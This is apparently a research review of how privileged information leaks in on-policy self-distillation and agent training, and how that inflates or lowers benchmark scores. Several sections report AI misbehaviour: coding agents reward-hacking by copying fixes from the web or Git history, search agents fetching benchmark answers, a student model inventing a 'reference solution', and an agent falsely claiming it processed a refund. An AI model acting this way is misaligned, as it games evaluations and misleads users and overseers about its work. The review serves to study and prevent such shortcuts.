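Yang and colleagues tested their account on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads both text and images. They used about 123,000 problems that a smaller model had failed on all four attempts. The teacher saw correct worked solutions written by a much larger model. At test time, the student saw only the problem.

The trained student began to refer to a solution that wasn't there. In one answer about whether a sample mean was close enough to a population mean, it assumed there were nine prices because "the reference solution uses 9 values". It later wrote that "the reference solution says 'No'", which contradicted its own calculation, and started to recheck its work.

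Such mentions became steadily more frequent over 100 training steps. Unaided accuracy on validation problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The KL divergence between teacher and student dropped briefly, then levelled off near its starting value. When the teacher was instead a separate model that saw only the problem, the divergence kept falling, which fits the idea that information hidden from the student limits how far the divergence can fall.

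They also tried two narrower training targets. One kept only the teacher's most likely token, and the other only the student's most likely token, weighted using the teacher's probability for it. Mentions increased with all three targets and were most frequent with the teacher's top token and least frequent with the student's.

Yang and colleagues attribute this order to "leakage bandwidth", the number of tokens through which the answer can affect an update. Bandwidth alone would not have predicted the order, because the full target has the widest bandwidth but came second. To explain this, they add that the teacher's top token carries the answer in a more concentrated form.

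The early peak may also have other causes. The OPSD runs used a learning rate ten times higher than the reinforcement learning runs, following the method's original settings, and a higher rate can make a model deteriorate sooner. The teacher was also updated with the student's weights every ten steps, whereas Zhao and colleagues had kept it frozen. If the student started to mention a reference solution, the updated teacher would therefore be more likely to mention one too.

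The damage was limited in Yang and colleagues' main comparison. OPSD averaged 52.5% unaided on five benchmarks, one point above the untrained model and 1.4 points below reinforcement learning. The best score, 56.2%, came from their own rival method, RLSD, in which the answer affects only the size of each update. Independent replication would strengthen the case against OPSD. *DemoPSD* (2026) extends the argument to a related method, SDPO, but cites Yang and colleagues for the proof.

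### Is the answer really random?

The floor exists only if the same question has several possible solutions. In most training sets, each question comes with just one. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) notes that in standard OPSD a single complete reference solution determines the target at every position. If a student had memorised every question with its solution, its loss on those questions could fall to zero, as in the last row of the four-file table.

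Yang and colleagues acknowledge that each question has one recorded solution, but they treat it as random because the student can neither see it nor derive it from the question. That is reasonable for new questions, whose solutions the student doesn't know. For training questions, it assumes that the student hasn't memorised them. If the student is also learning to map each question to its answer, the loss can be reduced.

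Memorisation probably played little part in their experiment. At the batch size they report, 100 steps would cover about 25,600 questions, or a fifth of the training set, so the student would have seen few if any questions twice. Remembering one question's solution wouldn't lower the loss on the next. The mentions of a reference solution must have come from a habit that carried over between questions.

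The average gradient can teach such a habit by itself. The teacher always has a reference solution in its prompt, so it is somewhat more likely to write "the reference solution says". Averaging over solutions doesn't remove this tendency, because it doesn't depend on any particular solution. On this reading, the student learned to refer to a solution it didn't have, and then had to make up its contents. The mentions are a real leak from the teacher's prompt, but they are weak evidence that the student had learned any answers.

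Measurements by Hossain and colleagues support this. In Qwen3-1.7B, a difference in prompt format accounted for 55.0% of the initial divergence between teacher and student, and the block that introduces the solution, with its instructions, accounted for 15.4%. Only 29.6% came from the solution's content, and that share was 17.3% for a model with four billion parameters. Much of the training signal is therefore the same for every question. Several studies cited in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) found that students may improve even without a solution to the problem at hand.

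### A student that kept quiet about its hints

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, looked for the same symptom in agents and didn't find it in the student. Their tasks included customer service for a simulated shop and travel planning. The privileged information came from a stronger model's successful attempts and took one of three forms: the tool calls with their arguments, the tool names only, or a short summary that the trained model wrote for itself.

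In their main method, the same model weights serve as both teacher and student. The teacher attempts the task with the hint and is rewarded for success, while the student does not get the hint. Depending on the setting, training updates the teacher's behaviour, the student's or both.

The researchers searched every message for ten expressions, including "privileged information", "secret", "correct tool calls" and "hint", and counted a trajectory as leaking if any appeared. The share of leaking trajectories rose during training with all three kinds of hint. It was highest when the hint gave only tool names, although this reveals less than tool names with arguments. How often trajectories openly mention the hint is evidently a poor measure of how much information the teacher has.

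Penaloza and colleagues then subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each occurrence of a flagged word. The penalty reduced leakage, "but not substantially", and task performance hardly changed. They also tested Qwen3-8B as the student, without hints, over 300 training steps, and the flagged words did not become meaningfully more common in its output.

Their students also improved. On held-out travel-planning tasks, Qwen3-8B's unaided score rose from 23.6% to between 40.7% and 44.1% with the main method, and to 37.5% with their version of OPSD. Reinforcement learning without hints reached 27.5%.

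| | Yang and colleagues | Penaloza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Reasoning about text and images | Using tools over several turns |
| What the teacher saw | A complete worked solution | Tool calls or a short summary |
| Training signal | The teacher's probabilities | Task reward plus a penalty for teacher–student differences |
| Penalty for mentioning the hint | None reported | Yes, in the final experiments |
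| Mentions by the student at test time | Rose over 100 steps | No meaningful rise over 300 steps |

The task reward may be one reason for the different results, because it favors steps that work, regardless of the teacher's output. But adding a reward doesn't necessarily fix distillation. When Yang and colleagues combined OPSD with reinforcement learning, the average unaided score was 52.9%, below the 53.9% for reinforcement learning alone.

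The direction of imitation may matter more. When Penaloza and colleagues train the teacher role, they keep it close to the student by penalizing steps that the student would be unlikely to take. In one setting, they train only the teacher. The student improves because it shares the teacher's weights, without ever having to reproduce the teacher's unexplained choices.

The customer-service hints were also easier to do without, because the agent can often recover the same information at test time. If the hint contains a customer's ID, the agent can ask for an email address and use it to find the ID. A student solving a mathematics problem may have no similar way to recover a worked solution that it couldn't derive.

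No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The word search also finds only explicit mentions. It would miss a student that had learned to skip the lookup and invent a customer's ID, or one that named a file at random without mentioning a fix.

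## When does a leak raise a measured score, and when does it lower one?

An agent can score higher than it could alone if the test prompt contains part of the solution, if the solution is in the project's files or on the web, or if the test reuses tasks from training. On new tasks where the agent has no access to the solution, a leak in the training data usually lowers the score compared with training on similar data without the leak.

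Most of the large recorded score gaps come from the test setup. The best evidence that training itself can inflate scores comes from reinforcement learning in environments where the agent could look up the fix.

The four-file task shows how a student can come first in one test and last in another. Suppose one student usually runs the failing test. A second has memorised the training tasks and guesses on anything else. A third has learned to read the fix in the project's history, and guesses when the fix isn't there. If all three follow a hint that names the file, they find the right file this often:

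| Student | File named in the prompt | Fix left in the history | Training tasks reused | New tasks, no access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually runs the test | 100% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Has memorised the training tasks | 100% | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Reads the history | 100% | 100% | 25% | 25% |

Only the last column ranks the students by what they can do alone.

### Help in the prompt

*From Patches to Trajectories* measured the effect of each kind of help derived from a fix. Two teacher models attempted about 1,800 training issues, once at each of five levels of help.

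| What the solver received | Qwen3-Coder-480B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 29% | 35% |
| Also facts about the code and its behaviour | 65% | 61% |
| Also a script that reproduces the bug | 84% | 89% |
| Also an analysis of the cause | 86% | 90% |
| Also a plan for the fix | 94% | 97% |

The facts alone added 36 and 26 points, although they described only the unfixed code. An unaided agent could have found each fact by reading files or running programs, but knowing which facts mattered was harder, and that knowledge came from the fix. A hint can therefore reveal much of a solution without stating any of it.

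Unaided attempts that established more of the listed facts and milestones succeeded more often. The success rate was 53% to 66% in the top fifth of attempts and 10% to 19% in the bottom fifth, though easier bugs may account for some of this difference.

No training took place between the levels, so the rise of 62 to 65 points is purely an effect of the prompt.

A developer might use aided scores to choose training material, on the assumption that the most helpful hint will teach the most. Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested this assumption on three agent benchmarks. For each hint $I$, they calculated what they call PI utility, where PI stands for privileged information:

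$$U(I) = \text{success with } I \text{ in the prompt} - \text{success without it}$$

The same untrained model produces both scores. The researchers then trained the model by OPSD and tested it without the hint.

In the household game ALFWorld, some hints were records of a stronger model's successful run. The table shows results for the student model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with hints from GLM-5.2. Before training, the student won 10.4% of the test games unaided.

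| What the hint contained | Aided gain before training | Unaided success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 57.9 points | 71.7% |
| Actions and reasoning | 54.5 points | 84.0% |
| Actions and observations | 47.0 points | 86.9% |
| All three | 39.5 points | 87.9% |

The two columns rank the hints in opposite orders. With the list of actions, models copied 71% to 89% of their moves word for word, which a student without the list can't do. The list gave the highest aided gain of the four formats for almost every combination of student and hint source, yet it trained the worst student in all six. (The trained scores are slightly optimistic, because each is the best average over three consecutive checkpoints.)

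The longer hints produced lower aided gains partly because each ended with the move that won the game, and the models often tried that move first. One model tried to put a pepper shaker on the countertop before picking it up, which had no effect. Between 52% and 96% of attempts with the two longer formats that included observations began with the winning move.

A model's score when it can read a hint can understate how much it would gain from training on that hint. When the 30-billion-parameter student could read full transcripts from Qwen3.7-Plus, its success rate was 2.8 points lower than without them. Training on the same transcripts raised its unaided score from 27.8% to 87.4%.

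Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers, made a more worrying mistake on the customer-service benchmark τ²-retail. When its hint was a full transcript that included the stronger model's reasoning, it called no tool in 33% of episodes, and most of its replies in those episodes quoted an order number or a price from the hint. One customer wanted to exchange a pair of wireless earbuds for a cheaper pair. The model immediately replied that it had processed the exchange and refunded 26.48 dollars, but it had done neither. When the hint left out the reasoning, the share of episodes without a tool call fell to 0.7%.

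These episodes failed because the benchmark compares the final state of the order database with the correct state. They might have passed a benchmark that checked only the reply. The same leak could therefore raise or lower an aided score, depending on what the benchmark checks.

Zou and colleagues also changed ALFWorld so that success depended only on submitting a key, which the game reveals once the player finishes the task. With the key in its prompt, the student scored 98.1%, but training on that hint did not change its unaided score. When the hint contained the full run, replacing the correct key with a wrong one changed the gain from having the hint in the prompt by 25 points but had almost no effect on the trained student.

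Aided gains sometimes predict trained performance. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated phone and shopping apps, the rank correlation between the two was 0.81 to 0.96, but on ALFWorld it was negative for two of the three students. The models had not yet trained on the hints when these aided scores were measured, so none of the scores shows inflation caused by training.

### Answers the agent can look up

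Many coding benchmarks use bugs that developers have already fixed in public, so the fix may be on the web or in the agent's copy of the project. Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, stores each change as a commit. The agent starts from the commit just before the fix, but its folder may still contain later commits, including the fix.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. A language model read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, at its maximum effort setting, without being told which attempts had passed. It found that the agent had copied the fix from the web in 57% of attempts and from the project's history in 9%. Among successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

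Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access, except for downloads of software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor has an interest in the result because it makes Composer 2.5 and prefers private benchmarks such as its own, but its own model had the larger drop.

Judging by the two Opus figures, counting lookups seems to overstate inflation. If 63% of the successful attempts behind its 87.1% score involved retrieval, those attempts contributed about 55 points, yet removing access lowered the score by only 14. Opus could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without retrieval. Even the 14-point drop may overstate the inflation, because the stricter setup also blocked ordinary documentation. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that lookups increased when the prompt told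 the model to keep working without stopping.

An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than one point in Cursor's test. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found a larger effect for the same model on the same benchmark, where removing only the later history lowered its score from 57.5% to 50.6%. The model had displayed the fix in just 4.7% of tasks, so part of the drop must have come from other ways of reading the history, or from chance. The two studies may disagree because their agents ran under different instructions. Qwen3.6 27B scored 17.1 points higher when instructed to inspect the history than with the later history removed. Inflation therefore depends on both whether the agent can read the later history and whether it tends to do so.

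Agents that search the web can find benchmark answers in a similar way. *Glasseek* compared five search agents before and after blocking pages that host benchmark material. One of them, Agents-A1, sought such material in 11.2% of its attempts. Blocking lowered its accuracy on those questions from 91.6% to 46.5%. Its overall accuracy fell from 63.4% to 58.3%, about what a 45-point drop on 11.2% of the questions would produce. The other four agents lost between 0.1 and 2.7 points.

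All these comparisons keep the trained model fixed and change what it can access, so they measure how much the test setup inflates the score. They can't show whether the model learned to look up answers during training.

### Training that teaches the lookup

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter coding agent with reinforcement learning in containers that still held the repository's later commits. The share of attempts that used a Git command to reach past the starting commit rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Attempts with such lookups earned 0.30 more reward on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that difference may reflect ordinary learning, since attempts late in training included more lookups and also came from a better-trained model.

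GRPO can make a rare lookup common. Suppose that seven of eight attempts at a hard task fail, and the eighth passes because it read the fix. GRPO gives the successful attempt an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Without the lookup, all eight would have failed and the task would have contributed nothing to training. On the hardest tasks, looking up the fix may be the only behaviour that training rewards.

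This is the clearest case of training that raises a score without an equal rise in unaided ability, although the score was the training reward, not a benchmark result. According to *Arctic-SWE*, the current SWE-bench Verified images contain no later history, while those for SWE-bench Pro still include the fix. At test time, an agent that relied on the history would therefore gain nothing from the habit on Verified but could gain a great deal on Pro. *Arctic-SWE* also points out that stricter test conditions can correct the score of an agent that has learned to retrieve answers, but the agent needs retraining.

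Other developers have found the same problem. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents used Git history to find the reference commit during reinforcement learning, and that the developers then hid the history. *Avalon-M1* (2026) found 60 training environments that returned some form of the reference to the model, most often through feedback, tool results or error messages. Two collections, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, included the full project history with the fix. *From Patches to Trajectories* takes its issues from SWE-Gym, so a teacher in that study that was never shown the fix could still have found it, unless the history was inaccessible.

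*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) argues that frontier coding models look up answers because they learned this shortcut in environments like these. The *Arctic-SWE* run fits that explanation, but tests of finished models can't establish where a behavior came from. Composer 2.5's large drop in Cursor's audit can't establish it either.

Supervised fine-tuning could plausibly teach the same habit if a demonstration includes a command that displays the fix. Such a demonstration could pass a check for unsupported steps, because the agent read the fix before using it. Filtering for success would also favour it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that a model retrieved solution material in 4.32% of its attempts at training tasks. Those attempts succeeded 72.3% of the time, 12.35 points above the baseline. Keeping only successful attempts would therefore raise the share that retrieved solution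 material from 4.3% to about 5.2%.

No published experiment appears to compare students fine-tuned with and without such demonstrations. *SWE-Master* (2026) comes closest. It blocked lookups during both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then allowed Git commands at test time. The fine-tuned student's score on SWE-bench Verified changed from 57.8% to 57.0%, and the score after reinforcement learning fell from 61.4% to 58.4%.

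The developers suggest that the students had never learned to use the history well. But both changes are small enough to be chance, given how much single-run scores vary on this benchmark. If their test images no longer contained the later history, even a skilled search would have found nothing.

### Test tasks that repeat training tasks

Memorised answers raise a score only when the same tasks or facts come up again. The closest measured case in agent training is Zou and colleagues' AppWorld experiment, which combined OPSD with reinforcement learning. With full trajectories as hints, the student reached nearly 100% success on its training tasks but only 39.1% on the test tasks. The student saw no hint on either set of tasks.

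A developer who tested this agent on its training tasks would overstate its performance on new ones by about 60 points. The hints are not the only cause. AppWorld has only 90 training tasks, and at 18 tasks per step for 150 steps, the student would have practised each one about 30 times. That much repetition encourages memorisation even without a leak, though Zou and colleagues suggest that the hints speed it up. Reinforcement learning without hints scored 42.9% on the test tasks, slightly better than this combination, so the near-perfect training score did not reflect greater ability on new tasks.

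To isolate the leak's effect, researchers would need to train two students on the same tasks, one with leaked demonstrations and one with clean ones, and test both on repeated and new tasks. If the leak encourages memorisation, the student trained on leaked demonstrations should have a larger gap between its scores on repeated and new tasks.

Other cases involve knowledge from earlier stages of training. In a cricket-betting environment that *Avalon-M1* examined, the agent won 61.8% of its bets, compared with the 57.5% implied by a well-calibrated market. This is consistent with the model remembering some match results. *Glasseek* found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of the questions in BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, without searching, while smaller open models averaged 1.5%.

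The 28% means that a high BrowseComp score partly reflects memory, although the benchmark is meant to measure search. The figure is not a direct measure of inflation, because GPT-5.5 might have found many of those answers by searching, and the facts may have come from ordinary training text instead of from the benchmark.

Repeated tasks can also be hard to spot. *Arctic-SWE* drew its training tasks from three collections that name tasks differently, so the same bug could appear under two names. It therefore compared projects as well as task names. Of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, only Flask appeared in the main set of 7,500 training tasks, with a single task that was different from the benchmark's one Flask task.

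None of these cases shows that leaked demonstrations in particular inflated a score on repeated tasks. The AppWorld gap is large, but it mixes the effect of the hints with ordinary overfitting.

### New tasks with no access to the answer

A leak does not inflate scores on new tasks, but it can make the agent better or worse at them, depending on the comparison. Training on leaky data often produces better results than no training, as in the security and ALFWorld experiments, but usually worse results than similar training without the leak.

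The groundedness experiment in *From Patches to Trajectories* allows both comparisons. These are unaided scores on SWE-bench Verified, all with the same teacher:

| Demonstrations used for training | 32B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts by a teacher not shown the fix | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Edited with the fix, no groundedness check | 43.2% | 35.0% |
| Edited with the fix, groundedness check applied | 50.4% | 43.2% |

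Even without the check, the larger student did slightly better than with conventional demonstrations, but the smaller one lost all the benefit of the edited data.

The drops from removing the check are striking because the check covers so few steps. It applies only to steps that the curator rewrites, which can be at most one in each ten-step window. To pass, a rewritten step must name only files and functions that appeared in earlier output, and a language model must judge that the step's claims follow from what the agent has seen.

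But the experiment doesn't isolate leakage, because the same check also catches ordinary errors, such as an invented file name or a wrong diagnosis. Removing the check also changes which candidate steps the method selects, so the rest of the trajectory can change too. The experiment also kept a second safeguard, which gave no credit to a step that reached a milestone before its prerequisites. The unchecked demonstrations may therefore have contained fewer leaks than a simpler method would produce.

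Each student attempted each task only once. The larger student's score dropped by 36 of 500 tasks, somewhat more than the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found. The second student's similar drop makes chance a less likely explanation, but repeated runs would show whether chance explains the drops.

*SWE-Trail* (2026) reports results that similarly favour using earlier attempts at the same issue to guide the collection of new trajectories, without placing those attempts in the agent's prompt as advice.

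*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) isolated the teacher's extra information more cleanly, though in competition mathematics rather than agent tasks. The student was Qwen3-1.7B with extended reasoning switched on. The teacher, the larger Qwen3-8B, was given either the problem alone or the problem with a worked solution, and it scored the student's own attempts. The student was always tested without the solution.

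| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average unaided accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Larger teacher that sees only the problem | 39.2% |
| Larger teacher that also sees the solution | 35.0% |
| OPSD, with the student's own starting model as teacher and the solution in view | 30.8% |

The middle two rows differ only in whether the teacher saw the solution, and showing it turned a 2.0-point gain into a 2.2-point loss. With OPSD, the loss grew to 6.4 points, or 17% of the original score. OPSD also lowered the average scores of all four other reasoning models Kaur and colleagues tested, by 0.8 to 5.7 points. The averages cover 90 problems with 16 attempts at each. Repeat training runs with three random seeds also scored below the original models.

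The results also depend on how long the model may think. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. With a limit of 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, they did the same or worse. Training had shortened their answers, which helps under a tight limit but keeps the models from benefiting from a generous one. A developer who tested only with a tight limit might report a real improvement and miss the loss at higher limits.

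Kaur and colleagues trace the loss to points where the reasoning could go several ways, often marked by words such as "wait" or "maybe". With the full solution in view, the teacher had less reason to consider alternatives. The median share of such points in a reasoning model's attempts fell from about 8.3% to 3.5%. Where the student had begun to reconsider, ordinary distillation encouraged it to keep doing so, while distillation with the solution discouraged it. The trained student used fewer words expressing doubt or checking, even allowing for its shorter answers. A teacher that saw only the final answer caused a smaller loss, as expected if this explanation is right.

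Zou and colleagues found a similar loss in an agent. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 62.6% of τ²-retail tasks unaided before OPSD, and 46.9% after training with GLM-5.2's actions and observations as hints. The same kind of hint improved the Instruct model of the same size, from 36.7% to 44.5%. It also improved the thinking model on ALFWorld, from 47.0% to 92.1%, so neither the hint nor the type of model alone determines the result.

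The paper suggests that the thinking model already had a good approach to customer service, which the hints disrupted. Before training, it solved 88.9% of the tasks at least once in four tries. That would explain why the weaker Instruct model benefited, but it fits the mathematics results less well, because the weakest of the five models lost the most there.

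## How much of the training gain comes from the answer itself?

In mathematics, usually little of the gain comes from the answer itself. Student models often improve as much, or more, when the teacher model is given the solution to a different problem. But in a text game about household chores, the gain fell by more than two thirds when the teacher was given the record of a different task.

A student may improve after OPSD because the teacher's prompt contains the solution. But any worked solution also changes the teacher's style, for example by making it hesitate less, and training can bring out ability the model already had but rarely used. A before-and-after comparison doesn't separate these effects.

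### The placebo design

Researchers can separate the effects with a placebo, as in a drug trial. They keep the problems, the starting model and the loss the same, but replace the true solution with material that can't reveal the answer, such as the solution to another problem. They then test every student unaided on new problems. If $S$ is the unaided score, the total gain splits in two:

$$S_{\text{true}} - S_{\text{untrained}} = \big(S_{\text{true}} - S_{\text{placebo}}\big) + \big(S_{\text{placebo}} - S_{\text{untrained}}\big)$$

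The first bracket is the benefit of having the right solution, and the second is everything else. If the placebo works as well as the true solution, the first bracket is zero and leaked answers can't explain the gain. If the placebo works better, the first bracket is negative, which means the right solution hurt performance even though there was an overall gain.

A positive first bracket is harder to interpret because it shows that information about the specific task mattered, but not that the student learned any answers. A teacher with access to the solution may simply be better at telling good steps from bad ones.

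The split also assumes that the placebo does not harm the teacher. Misleading text can make a teacher worse, and the first bracket would then overstate the value of the solution.

### Solutions to other problems

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, gave the teacher a different solved problem, with a note that it was neither a solution nor a hint. They tested the students on three mathematics competitions of 30 problems each. These are the average unaided scores:

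| Model | Untrained | Teacher saw the true solution | Teacher saw another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9% | 40.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7% | 23.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 31.1% | 41.4% |

(The smallest model scores highest before training because it was the only one tested in thinking mode, in which Qwen3 models write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer.)

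The placebo matched the true solution for the smallest model and beat it for the other two. But each trained score comes from a single training run, and the sizes of the gaps are sensitive to the prompt's layout. When Ichihara and colleagues moved the blank filler in the 4B model's prompts from the end to the start, the model's score fell to 20.0% with the true solution and rose to 30.8% with the placebo.

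They then varied what the 4B model's teacher saw. These are unaided scores on one of the competitions, AIME 2024:

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Score |
|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 23.2% |
| The true solution | 30.8% |
| A different solved mathematics problem each time | 31.5% |
| The same solved algebra problem every time | 35.8% |
| The same algebra problem with an error that changes its answer | 36.0% |
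| Solved physics problems | 18.7% |
| The true final answer only | 18.7% |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 5.2% |
| Nothing | 1.2% |

Repeating one wrong solution to one unrelated problem throughout training worked at least as well as using the true solutions, even though the student can't have learned any answers from it. But the material had to resemble a real piece of mathematics, since physics problems and a trivial sum both lowered the score.

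The collapse in the last row is puzzling. A teacher that sees nothing extra starts out identical to the student, so the loss is zero and training should change nothing. The collapse must have some other cause, such as a side effect of the training setup, so this row is a poor baseline for judging the others.

### Teachers with no solution at all

A teacher without a solution can still differ from its student if it runs in thinking mode and the student doesn't. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, used this to test both kinds of control. Their students never used thinking mode in training or in the main tests. The scores are unaided averages over four mathematics benchmarks, after training on mathematics problems:

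| Teacher | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 25.3% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Not thinking, true solution | 24.4% | 37.3% | 59.5% |
| Not thinking, another problem's solution | 34.3% | 44.5% | 67.6% |
| Thinking, true solution | 36.1% | 57.5% | 59.4% |
| Thinking, no solution | 32.0% | 48.5% | 60.3% |

When the teacher wasn't thinking, the placebo beat the true solution by 7 to 10 points at every model size. With a thinking teacher, the true solution made almost no difference to the largest model but added about 4 and 9 points for the smaller ones. When Shrestha and Tessier trained on science questions instead, that benefit disappeared, and the smallest model did better on all three science benchmarks without the solution.

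The gains over the untrained model in the second and third rows are less reliable than the gap between the two rows, because Shrestha and Tessier tested both students with a setting that discourages repeated words but tested the untrained model without it.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, ran a similar comparison with three training runs per condition. After 100 steps, students whose thinking teacher was given only the problem scored 15.2 points higher at 4B and 8.6 points higher at 8B than students whose teacher was also given the solution. At 1.7B the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. At step 20, the students whose teacher had the solution were 1 to 2 points ahead, so the solution may help at first and do harm later.

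The two studies therefore disagree about the 4B model by more than 20 points. They used different training problems and benchmarks, and Shrestha and Tessier picked each student's best checkpoint, while Qiu and Agarwal compared students at a fixed training step. Neither difference obviously explains a gap that large.

Qiu and Agarwal also showed that teachers do use the solution. On hard problems that the 4B model had failed in all twelve earlier attempts, it scored 64.2% when given the right solution and 1.7% when given the solution to a different problem. But when they gave the teacher the solution and an attempt that contained an error, it flagged the error only 13% to 26% of the time, depending on model size. Knowing how to reach the answer was usually not enough for the teacher to find where the student had gone wrong, which is what a student most needs to learn.

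### Ability the model already had

Shrestha and Tessier's untrained 8B model averaged 19.3% on three competitions without thinking and 62.5% with it. None of their trained 8B students reached 62.5% without thinking. Training seems to have recovered part of what the model could already do. With thinking turned on, the student of a thinking teacher scored 64.45% if trained with solutions and 64.35% if trained without them, both about two points above the untrained model.

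They also measured which part of the teaching the student followed. Let $T$ and $N$ be the teacher's next-token probabilities with and without the solution, and let $P$ be the student's. The gap between teacher and student is then

$$\log T - \log P = \big(\log T - \log N\big) + \big(\log N - \log P\big)$$

The first bracket is what the solution adds, and the second is what the thinking teacher would have taught anyway. At the start of training on mathematics, the solution accounted for 46% of the 8B teacher's signal. The change in the student's predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.38 with the solution's part and 0.60 with the rest (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Putting a different problem and its solution in the teacher's prompt lowered the similarity with the solution's part by only about 0.05, so most of the change that seemed to come from the solution didn't depend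 on its being the right one.

The pattern of improvement also suggests that little of the gain comes from the answer itself. Ichihara and colleagues sorted 90 problems by how often the untrained 1.7B model solved them in 48 attempts. On the 22 problems it never solved, training added an average of 0.14 correct attempts, whether the teacher saw the true solution, another problem's solution (the placebo) or none. On problems it had solved 13 to 24 times, training added about five correct attempts. With thinking turned off, the 4B model did make some progress on problems it had never solved, but the placebo helped more than the true solution.

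### A loss that can push the student away

Why would an irrelevant solution help? He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, trace the effect to a detail of the loss. OPSD caps how much any single vocabulary token can add to the KL divergence at each position. A token $v$ contributes $q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$, where $q$ is the teacher's probability and $p$ the student's, so the tokens that hit the cap are ones the teacher favours more than the student does. Once a token hits the cap, the gradient for its logit changes from $p(v) - q(v)$ to

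$$Q\,p(v)$$

where $Q$ is the teacher's total probability for all the uncapped tokens. This is never negative, so training lowers the token's logit although the teacher wanted it raised.

Suppose the student gives "so" and "wait" a probability of 50% each, while the teacher gives them 70% and 30%. The contribution of "so" is $0.7\ln 1.4$, or about 0.24. If that exceeds the cap, $Q$ is 0.3 and the gradients are $+0.15$ for "so" and $-0.15$ for "wait". Training then makes the student more likely to write "wait", even though the teacher prefers "so".

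A solution in the prompt makes the teacher less likely to revise its reasoning, so pushing the student away from that teacher lengthens the student's reasoning. With a cap of $10^{-7}$, He and colleagues' 8B student moved away from its teacher throughout training. Its answers more than doubled in length, and its unaided score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.3% to 49.6%. Without a cap, students moved towards the teacher, wrote less and generally scored worse.

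This effect hardly depended on whether the solution was relevant. Among tokens whose probability changed noticeably both with a true solution in context and with an unrelated one, over 91% changed in the same direction in both cases. He et al. then built a loss that pushes the student away from the teacher. It raised the 4B model from 23.1% to 55.8% with true solutions and to 60.4% with unrelated ones, before the answers grew so long that they hit the length limit.

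This could also explain why placebos sometimes win. Pushing a student away from a teacher given the answer may also push it away from correct steps, while using an unrelated solution avoids this problem. The placebo's clear wins in both August studies came with caps of $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-7}$. With the looser cap of 0.05 on Ichihara and colleagues' smallest model, the placebo and the true solution performed about equally. Results with very tight caps are therefore weak evidence of how a leaked answer affects a student when training actually pulls it towards the teacher.

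The cap can't be the whole explanation, because Qiu and Agarwal used a cap of 0.05 and still found that solutions hurt. He et al. also ran ordinary distillation from a stronger teacher without relying on the cap. The student's average rose from 35.6% to 53.6% when the teacher saw only the problem, and to 51.2% when the teacher also saw the solution.

### Where the right solution helps in mathematics

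*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* found a small benefit from giving the teacher the right solution. Its Qwen3-1.7B students, tested in thinking mode, gained 1.8 points when the teacher was given no reference, 1.7 when it was given a wrong answer and 3.1 when it was given a polished solution. The 1.3-point difference between the polished solution and no reference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the six kinds of reference tested.

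In SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, training with a full reasoning trace added 2.0 points after 50 steps. But when the same students answered without thinking, the one trained with the trace scored 10.6 points lower than the one trained without it.

The second family matters because nearly all the other placebo results come from Qwen models. Robert and Qader warn that even random training signals can raise Qwen's scores on reasoning benchmarks, an effect that studies haven't found in the Llama and OLMo families. They ask for controls with empty or random privileged information, and for replication outside Qwen.

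A solution can also help when part of the teacher's signal is filtered out. Qiu and Agarwal tested Purified OPSD, a method that discounts the part of the signal that comes from the solution alone. With both teacher and student in thinking mode, it left students 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained models, while standard OPSD left them 1.9 to 3.6 points below. A teacher without a solution would have taught nothing in this setup, so the gain depended on having some reference. Testing whether that reference had to be the right solution would require a run with an unrelated one.

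### Which kinds of information help

Robert and Qader's review covers seven kinds of privileged information in mathematical reasoning: final answers, full solutions, partial solutions, plans or hints, critiques of the student's errors, marking criteria and feedback from running code. It concludes that this information helps only if the student can reconstruct it at test time. On this view, the final answer is the riskiest kind, and hints and critiques are among the safest.

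Some evidence supports this ranking. In one comparison that the review cites, students of a stronger teacher scored 59.5% when the teacher was given the final answer, 63.0% when it was given nothing extra and 71.3% when it was given step-by-step hints. In another, critiques that rewrote only the student's wrong steps beat full solutions by 5.3 points.

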